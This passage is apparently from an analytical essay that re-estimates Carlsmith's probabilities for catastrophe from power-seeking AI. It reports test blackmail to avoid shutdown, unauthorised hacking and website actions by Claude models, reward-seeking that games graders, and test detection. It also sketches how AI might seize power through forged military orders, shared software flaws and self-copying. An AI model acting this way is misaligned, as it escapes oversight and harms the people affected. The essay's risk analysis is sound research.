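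Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to all users at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, a token being a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. The cost of an acceptable result depends on how often the work succeeds. The projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 each on average. If spending on the AI is capped at $150 a project and 16.1% of projects succeed, an acceptable result could cost up to about $930, which is more than the human's work was worth. At a success rate of 41.3%, it would cost at most about $360. The client would also have to pay somebody to find out which results were acceptable, and 新智元 reports that AI can't yet do this because automated judges overrated the work of one model, GPT-5.5, almost threefold.

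### How well forecasters have done

Todd, who writes about AI progress, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

His title is too strong in saying that almost everyone made this mistake, because the median forecasts for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were mostly close. The table combines some of these forecasts with figures from Todd and from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed a standing panel in April and May. The "time horizon", a measure devised by the evaluation group METR, is the length of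 software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (a test of hacking skill), 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
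| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss for 2025 was on hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power.

Most machine learning researchers badly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. Less than two years later, AI was solving important open problems by the hundred. (Todd himself had given a solution of the Millennium kind a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which he now calls far too low.) Whether capable agents will be built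 is the step that most clearly belongs to machine learning, but knowing how to train models evidently doesn't tell researchers how capable those models will become.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a median date of 2047.

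The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the probability of AGI is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, by 2050 and about 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. (Multiplying medians gives only a rough idea of what any one panellist thinks.) The second figure is close to Carlsmith's 65% by 2070. But a system that outdid good professionals in every such occupation would almost certainly have the abilities of an APS system, while an APS system could be very bad at most occupations. The panel's answers therefore imply a probability for Carlsmith's first step well above 60%. The panel answered before the advances of the summer and autumn.

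*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a much earlier date, forecasting that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI. The forecast starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues, who published in a hurry, warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their date is earlier than the panel's 2050 partly because they were forecasting the automation of one occupation, while the panel was forecasting the automation of all of them. Automating one occupation may be enough for Carlsmith's purposes if it is the one that builds AI. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows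 development down by much, which machine learning researchers are in no special position to judge.

### Why people build agents

Carlsmith gave the second step 80%, mainly because AI agents would be useful. Running a company, a laboratory or an army means choosing actions for their effects, often in situations that nobody has met before, so an AI that couldn't plan could do only part of the work. He gave less weight to two technical possibilities. Training an agent might be the cheapest way to get a system that learns new tasks quickly, and planning might emerge in a system trained to do something else, such as predict text. He counts both as incentives to build agents, in the same sense that people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones if the cheapest method uses flammable wood, even though nobody wants the tables to be flammable.

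Carlsmith also had reasons to doubt the second step. Translating languages and classifying proteins didn't seem to need an agent, and he thought people had often been wrong to predict that a machine would need the same abilities as a human doing the same job. A company might also automate its chief executive's planning with several specialised programs, one to propose plans, another to predict earnings and a third to check whether a panel of judges would call the plan legal and ethical. That would not make the second step false, because Carlsmith counts the programs together as a single system that plans. The step fails only if the useful programs, taken together, never form such a system.

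Since then companies have built agents and found customers for them. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through accounts the customer connects. They are evidence against Carlsmith's worry that the market might prefer tools that don't plan, though they may fall far short of his APS systems.

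Competition adds to the incentive. Growiec and Prettner argue that a firm which would rather keep people in charge of its decisions may have to hand those decisions to AI once its rivals cut costs by doing so. They think this pressure is perhaps strongest in military uses. It is not equal everywhere. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who analyse the AI industry, say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around the fields where they expect the best models to be worth most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and the improvement of AI itself. That list overlaps heavily with Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power. If buyers in other fields, such as estate agents, are reluctant to pay for the best model, that is therefore weak evidence about the incentive to build a dangerous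 one.

States compete too. In November 2026 Nvidia, which makes many of the most advanced AI chips, stopped sending them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules to limit China's use of data centres abroad, according to a Verge report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Economists can estimate what such controls cost each side. Scholars of international relations can assess whether the American and Chinese governments would ever agree to stop building more capable agents. Such an agreement, if enforced, is probably now the most likely way for the second step to fail.

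### Whether slow adoption lowers the probability

Economists have good reason to expect less from AI than its test scores suggest, because people take a long time to make use of a new technology. Firms have to rearrange their work around it, and Growiec and Prettner cite research on a "J-curve", in which productivity stagnates or even falls before it rises. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades. One of their examples is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. The large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around it.

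Current figures fit this account fairly well. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies report some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Todd adds that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

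Some of this may reflect the agents' limits rather than slow adoption. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. If an agent does worse at real work than its scores imply, a firm has good reason not to buy it. That explanation counts against the first step, at least as a claim about today's systems.

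Real delays in adoption have much less effect on Carlsmith's number. His first step is that somebody could build APS systems and his second is that somebody has strong reasons to, and neither requires most businesses to use them. A lag as long as electricity's, counted from 2026, would also end in 2066, before his deadline. It would matter far more to a forecast like Hubinger's, which covers only the next decade. Slow adoption would lower the probability of the second step if it left AI companies short of money, but their revenue has exceeded the forecasts. They can also use agents to speed up their own research, whether or not other businesses have reorganised to use them.

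Slow adoption would give researchers and governments more time before people depend on AI agents for anything vital. That could matter a great deal for the steps after the first two, so it would be a reason to lower the credences for those later steps but not for the first two.

### The total with both steps set to 1

Treating the first two steps as certain raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 9.9% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Certainty is an exaggeration, but assigning each of these steps 95% instead gives 8.9%, only one percentage point less. Raising the third step, on the difficulty of alignment, from 40% to 80% would add almost ten points to the 9.9%.

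The 9.9% keeps the later credences at their 2021 values, so it is not an up-to-date forecast. Carlsmith gave the third step 40% while allowing for agents that might not arrive until the 2060s, and he remarked that fifty years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. If agents arrive in the 2020s, alignment researchers lose most of that time, which is a reason to raise the 40%. But they also get real agents to study, and their findings could raise or lower it. In 2021, findings from chip engineers and investment economists could have nearly doubled the total through the first two steps, but further findings can now add little that way.

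## Whether those agents will be misaligned and seek power

Machine learning researchers' expertise is most relevant to the third and fourth of Carlsmith's steps, to which he gave 40% and 65%. No other field studies what objectives a system ends up with after training. But the third step also depends on which systems people would want to use.

### What the third step compares

Carlsmith distinguishes full alignment from practical alignment. A fully aligned system would never act on objectives its makers did not intend, in any physically possible situation, while a practically aligned system only has to behave well in the situations it will actually meet. His third step uses the practical standard and applies it only to power-seeking. Suppose an AI runs the electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. The AI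 is misaligned but not power-seeking, because it isn't trying to take over more computers or stop engineers from overruling it.

The third step is that a practically aligned system is much harder to build than one that will seek power but still looks attractive to deploy. People may deploy the dangerous system with no idea what it will do.

The claim that those agents will be misaligned and seek power could be false in two ways. Good behaviour might be fairly easy to produce, for instance if developers confine each system to a narrow job. Or dangerous systems might be easy to tell from safe ones, in which case people would avoid using them. For example, if a company can't stop its cleaning robots from killing cats, we should expect few people to use the robots.

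Rewarding an AI for doing well on some measure can go wrong even in simple cases. In one experiment that Carlsmith describes, researchers rewarded an AI in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Training can go wrong even when the measure is perfect. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze that a system trains on, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will notice until it is given a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

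### Experiments on reward-seeking

In nearly all training, as in the mazes, a grader is always present, meaning a program or person that scores what the model does. A model could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its makers want that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what the makers want.

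Their solution was to give models false beliefs. They took two copies of the same model and trained both on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of computer code, while someone else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. If f is the style, then

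grader gap = (rate of f when only the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when only the other party prefers f).

A model that cared only about its grader would score 100 percentage points, one that cared only about the other party −100, and one that ignored both 0.

Højmark and colleagues measured several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. It stayed small when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. Some documents implied that graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others implied the opposite. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about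 the grader than the early version's did. To check their method, the researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat its graders. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results are a reason to raise the estimate for the third step, mainly because reward-seeking makes a dangerous system easier to mistake for a safe one. A reward-seeker that thinks graders like safe behaviour will do well on safety tests, whatever it would do when nobody is grading. But the versions of o3 had no safety training, and developers do not normally release models in that state. Reward-seeking is also different from power-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on its current task, and Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives give a system less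 reason to gather power, which usually takes time to become useful. That is less reassuring if the model pleases its grader to protect a longer-term objective. The definition used by Højmark and colleagues covers both kinds of model, and their measure does not distinguish between them.

### Experiments on alignment training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their employer, Anthropic, had reported in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes acted harmfully in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave copies of one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of further training and measured each copy's average rate of misbehavior across three such tests.

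| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| Almost three times as much text of that kind | about 1% |
| A far smaller set in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 1% or less |

The last row is the most surprising, because the AI in those examples only gives advice and has no chance to do anything wrong itself. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also lasted through later reinforcement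 learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

If good behaviour carries over this well from one setting to another, practical alignment may be easier than many people feared, which is a reason to lower the estimate for the third step. But in the same study, training a model directly on scenarios like those in the tests improved its test scores without improving its behaviour on separate audits. Anthropic has released a model with this problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on such scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could easily train on such scenarios in good faith and release a model that looks much safer than it is, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

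Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, so their results do not refute those on reward-seeking. The percentages are also weak evidence of how often an agent in ordinary use would blackmail anyone. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, according to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus (quoted in a March 2026 post by the programmer Simon Willison). The scenarios can still reveal a real flaw, but people designed them to be vivid, not to represent an agent's usual work.

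### Incidents outside the laboratory

Some evidence from 2026 comes from models' effects on the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites without permission, both in tests and in the company's own work, including submitting a sensitive form and getting round restrictions on data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case a model told a local police department it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

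Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests of hacking ability in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. In nine of the test's 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

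Not all of this was clearly misalignment. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it results from a system's objectives. An AI that loses money because it is wrong about a share price may still have exactly the objective its owner wanted. In the four hacking cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that breaks into a real company's computers because it thinks they are simulated may have nothing wrong with its objectives. This explanation looks weaker for the British test, where the testers had enabled internet access on purpose.

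It is also hard to say how common such behaviour is. After finding the fourth hacking case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found no others as serious. But the search was deliberately broad, and many of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do similar harm. The rate of nine runs out of 43 is much higher, but it comes from a single test with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. We can't infer from either figure how an ordinary customer's agent would behave.

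The incidents are a modest reason to raise the probability of the third step, because Anthropic had not fully kept its agents within bounds despite strong commercial reasons to do so. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the fourth step, since the harm was tiny compared with a trillion dollars and getting data without paying for it is power-seeking only in a very weak sense.

### METR's review

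In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers posed by its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

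The reason Jurkovic and colleagues give matters more for Carlsmith's chain than their verdict. His third and fourth steps assume that people can already build APS systems. If today's models are safe because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, their safety is little evidence about systems strong enough to cause one. A reader could accept all of the paper's findings without changing either of Carlsmith's probabilities for these steps.

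The reassurance may also be weakening. An earlier Anthropic report, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), described the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company was calling it low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI doing AI research was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

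### How far the evidence reaches

One reason to be careful about reasoning from present models to stronger ones is that a stronger model may detect when it is being tested. In the British institute's test, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they detected the test.

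Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose we think a model is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that an aligned model would pass a certain safety test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only half the time, then after a pass the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%.

If a misaligned model can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability that the model is misaligned only to 49%. The recorded result is identical, but we have learned almost nothing from it. Engineers who test bridges don't have this problem, because a bridge can't recognise a test and change its behaviour to pass.

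Another reason is that a system's behaviour depends on what it could get away with. Carlsmith points out that most people don't try to found a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Their desires are the same in both cases, but the cheque takes far less effort to get. Similarly, a weak agent may refrain from seeking power only because it has never had an easy way to get it.

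Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because every leading company is using more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The experiments are still useful despite these reasons for caution. If developers build the first APS systems with methods like today's, findings about those methods will probably carry over better than the behaviour of any one model. Two such findings are that reward-seeking grew during a training run and that teaching a model reasons worked better than teaching it examples. The first is a reason to raise the probability of the third step and the second is a reason to lower it, but it's unclear by how much. On the present evidence, informed people could put the third step at either 20% or 60%. If the first two steps are treated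 as certain and the later ones are left at Carlsmith's values, the total would be 4.9% with the lower figure and 14.8% with the higher one.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

Experiments on present models can't settle whether much stronger systems would seek power, so people who expect them to also rely on the philosophical argument from instrumental convergence. The version in Carlsmith's report goes roughly as follows:

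1. A misaligned APS system makes plans in pursuit of an objective that its makers did not intend.
2. Power helps with almost any objective. An agent can usually achieve more if it has more money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off or changes its objective.
3. An APS system understands the world well enough to see this.
4. An agent that plans, and sees that something would help, will by default try to get it.
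5. So we should expect a misaligned APS system to seek power when it has the chance.

Under this argument, a system could seek power without being greedy or wanting power for its own sake. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the teams only for hiding and finding, but they learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This shows that AIs can learn to gather resources without being rewarded for it, though nobody was trying to discourage them.

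In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim that power helps with almost any objective. He uses decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely to make. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires, and that give it more choices later. He does not find a similar leaning towards other things often said to help with almost any objective, such as survival, self-improvement and gathering resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

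Defenders of the argument can make two replies. The first is that we can think of power as having more options, as Carlsmith suggests, and Gallow does find a leaning towards that. The second is that nobody will pick an APS system's desires at random. Companies want agents that can run factories and make money over many months, and resources are useful for nearly everything of that sort. But if we appeal to how developers really train their systems, we must also count that they train them not to grab power. Carlsmith accepts that this might work, and that a system might form a habit of never considering plans to grab power, much as most people rarely consider murder. However, he finds it hard to see how a system could reliably overlook something useful that it is well able to notice, and calls this "a delicate dance".

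David Thorstad, also a philosopher, makes a different objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a wide range of agents would seek power. Thorstad argues that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An agent may count as seeking power because it prefers to keep its options open, as a student does when putting off choosing a degree. To argue that this would lead to catastrophe, one must also show that the agent would pursue power to an extreme and at other people's expense.

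This gap weakens the third step less than the later ones, because the fourth and fifth steps cover how much power a system would seek and with what result. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could therefore keep the third step at 40% and lower the fourth and fifth. Decision theorists can work out what an agent with given desires would do, but only research on trained systems can show which desires those systems have, or whether they plan consistently enough for the theory to apply. Carlsmith says this part of his argument is one of the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead.

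### Who deploys a doubtful system

Whether the fourth step happens depends largely on the people who decide what to release. In Carlsmith's account, a developer weighs the chance that the system is unsafe against profit, prestige, the good it might do and the fear that a rival will release one first. Machine learning can improve the estimate of that chance, but it offers no special insight into the other factors.

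The chance that someone releases a dangerous system depends heavily on how many developers could do so. If twenty companies could, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company that goes ahead will also tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Real companies are not independent, since they share methods and face some of the same laws, so the true figure could be much lower. Economists and lawyers can help estimate it. Carlsmith notes that drug companies also gain from being first to market but don't abandon safety, possibly because regulation and liability stop them.

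Governments can intervene quickly when they want to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department effectively forced Anthropic to deactivate Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, call the move unprecedented and say the administration cited security concerns. This is a reason to lower the estimate for the fourth step, but only a little, because the same government had been pressing Anthropic to give the military broader access to its models, and an American order does not bind developers in other countries.

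### How organisations treat warnings

The warning shots that Carlsmith expects will help only if people act on them. Sociologists have studied how organisations respond to such incidents, and their findings are not very comforting. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, they came to accept that amount of damage, which made slightly worse damage seem acceptable the next time. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, and it could happen without anyone breaking the rules.

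Charles Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even careful operators should expect serious accidents when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody foresees and events move too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. Thousands of AI agents acting on one another's work would seem to meet both conditions. But Perrow was writing about systems such as nuclear reactors, which do not pursue objectives, so his theory bears more on how failures spread than on whether an AI would seek power.

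Anthropic has so far noticed and responded to its own warnings. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a testing environment and alerts a human. Still, a company may correctly describe each incident as minor and fail to see that the series is serious, as NASA did. A sociologist with access to Anthropic's meetings could probably judge better than an AI researcher whether the company is making the same mistake.

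A company that takes every warning seriously may still fix only the problems it can see. Carlsmith gives the example of training a system not to lie, which might teach it to avoid only lies that people would detect. The warnings would then stop, and people would have reason to think the problem was solved.

### What liability deters

Liability for damage gives companies a reason to be careful. Carlsmith mentions the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But a company can't pay more than it has, a limit that the economist Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company worth $200 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $2 billion, because it can't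 lose more than $200 billion. Liability therefore won't deter the company if it expects to make $5 billion from the release.

The fourth step also adds up the damage from all power-seeking systems. If a thousand agents from a dozen companies each caused a small part of that damage, victims would struggle to prove who owed them what. Liability therefore probably deters accidents like Boeing's much better than it deters the ones that matter most here, unless the law also requires insurance or allows penalties before any harm occurs.

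### The trillion-dollar threshold

Carlsmith chose $1 trillion as an example of high-impact damage. By the estimates he cites, Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, and COVID-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. Such totals depend heavily on what economists count. The COVID-19 figure, from David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, includes $7 million for each life lost. At that value, about 143,000 deaths would reach $1 trillion without any property damage.

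The $1 trillion threshold has little influence on the final estimate. If AI systems permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, the damage would exceed $1 trillion, so the fifth step can't happen without the fourth. Carlsmith gives the fourth step 65%, and the fifth 40% if the fourth happens, which makes 26% for both. With a $10 billion threshold, he might have given the fourth step 90%, but he would then have had to lower the fifth to about 29% to express the same beliefs. Both steps could also happen at once, with no earlier disaster as a warning, if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to take control.

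## Whether humanity would lose control for good

Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to his fifth step, in which misaligned AI systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good. Machine learning researchers can explain why such systems might seek power. Whether anyone could stop them depends on armies, courts, markets and computer networks, which researchers in other fields study.

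The systems don't have to act as one for humanity to lose control. Carlsmith counts their combined power and compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how people run the world even though no single person or institution rules it.

Humanity could lose control in at least three ways, and different fields have evidence about each.

| How humanity loses control | Part of Carlsmith's chain? | Fields with evidence |
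|---|---|---|
| One AI system, or a coordinated group, seizes power | Yes | Political science of coups; history of conquest; military studies; computer security |
| People slowly lose influence to the many systems they depend on | Only if those systems are misaligned and seek power | Economics of labour and bargaining; political theory; sociology |
| A few people seize power using AI | No, because the AI does what they want | Political science of coups; constitutional law; computer security |

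A finding about one way of losing control may have no bearing on the others. Suppose a reader's 40% consists of 25 points for seizure by AI systems and 15 for slow loss (an invented split). If military researchers persuaded her to halve the 25, her estimate would fall to 27.5%, and she would have no reason to change the 15. The total would drop from 9.9% to 6.8%, with the first two steps treated as certain and Carlsmith's other credences unchanged.

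### Seizure by AI systems

Political scientists have counted attempts to seize a state. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists coups, meaning illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. The Cline Center's larger *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%. Counting 281 conspiracies as failures too lowers the rate to 41%.

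Neither figure is a good estimate of an AI system's chances. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, whereas Carlsmith's step requires that people never get control back. Coups also happen in one country at a time, and mostly in poor ones. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, 22 of the 29 coups and attempts in the years after 2010 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' human development ranking, which covers 188 countries.

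The economist Francesco Capozza gives another reason in *When Coups Win* (2026). Plotters choose when to act, and the paper argues that they do so as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate of coups therefore measures how good the odds have to be before plotters will act, not how strong governments are. Similarly, a climber who sets out only in fine weather will reach most summits, but her record is poor evidence of how dangerous the mountains are.

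If AI systems also choose when to try to take control, failed attempts should reassure us less than we might expect. A system about to be replaced has little to lose and might act on a 10% chance of success, while one with plenty of time could wait until it was almost certain to succeed. We would then see a series of failures by systems that were running out of time, followed by an attempt with much better chances from one that had waited.

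Research on how coups succeed is more useful than their success rate. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will work. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so they try to join the side they expect other soldiers to join. A review in Australian Outlook mentions that success is closely related to the plotters' rank, presumably because generals can more easily convince everyone that they have already won than sergeants can. In Capozza's model, extra people add nothing to a plot unless they bring arms, command or closeness to the seat of power, and the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

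These findings are a reason to raise the probability of seizure, because they mean an attacker doesn't need the bigger army. An AI system that ran a country's military communications might forge orders, or convince each unit that the rest had given in. But soldiers who side with a general expect other soldiers to obey him too, and they would have little reason to expect others to obey an AI system acting in its own name. The system would therefore have to hide behind a human leader or control the weapons directly.

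How much control armies give to AI is therefore one of the most important things military researchers could find out. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, point out that every military technology meets operational, organisational and cultural obstacles, and expected these to slow the adoption of AI over the next decade. They also thought autonomous weapons unlikely to cause a global catastrophe soon, given the cost and production capacity required. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, but most of these obstacles lie in how armies buy and use equipment. If Maas and colleagues are right, a seizure of power in the next ten years is less likely than AI's abilities alone would suggest.

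Conquerors have usually needed local help. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall stresses the role of disease and of indigenous allies, who far outnumbered the Spaniards. The small Spanish force had better weapons, but it brought down the empire only by taking sides in an existing conflict. An AI system might find allies in the same way, among people who believe they are using it against a rival.

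Superior strength doesn't guarantee victory either. *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, examined wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but fewer than half of those fought after 1950. This is only a weak reason to lower the estimate, because some of the best-known weaker sides that won after 1950, such as the Algerians and the Vietnamese, outlasted a foreign power that could go home, whereas an AI system fighting to stay in existence could not withdraw.

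To disempower nearly everyone, a system would also have to succeed almost everywhere. Suppose it needs to control or neutralise the governments of all nine countries with nuclear weapons and has a 50% chance with each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of succeeding with all nine is 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. If all nine rely on software with the same flaws, it may succeed with either all of them or none, in which case its chance of succeeding with all nine is 50%.

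Which of these figures is closer to the truth depends on how much software the governments share. That is a question for security engineers and economists who study market concentration, not for scholars of coups. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through the interfaces that connect them to other software, so a failure at one of the three could affect many companies at once. But that figure covers only businesses, and the Chinese army is unlikely to run on American models. Rival governments' distrust of one another's software may be a valuable protection.

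Computer security also affects whether people could remove a system that had started to spread. Carlsmith notes that a system would be hard to eradicate once it had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that it might also break into critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining power. Its success would depend on how its abilities compare with the defences of its time, which AI will also have improved. In largely digital fields such as security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

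If security researchers found that defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, we should lower the probability of seizure considerably, provided that the defenders can trust their own AI. The same paper warns that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, in which case the defenders might be relying on AI that helps the attackers.

### Slow loss through dependence

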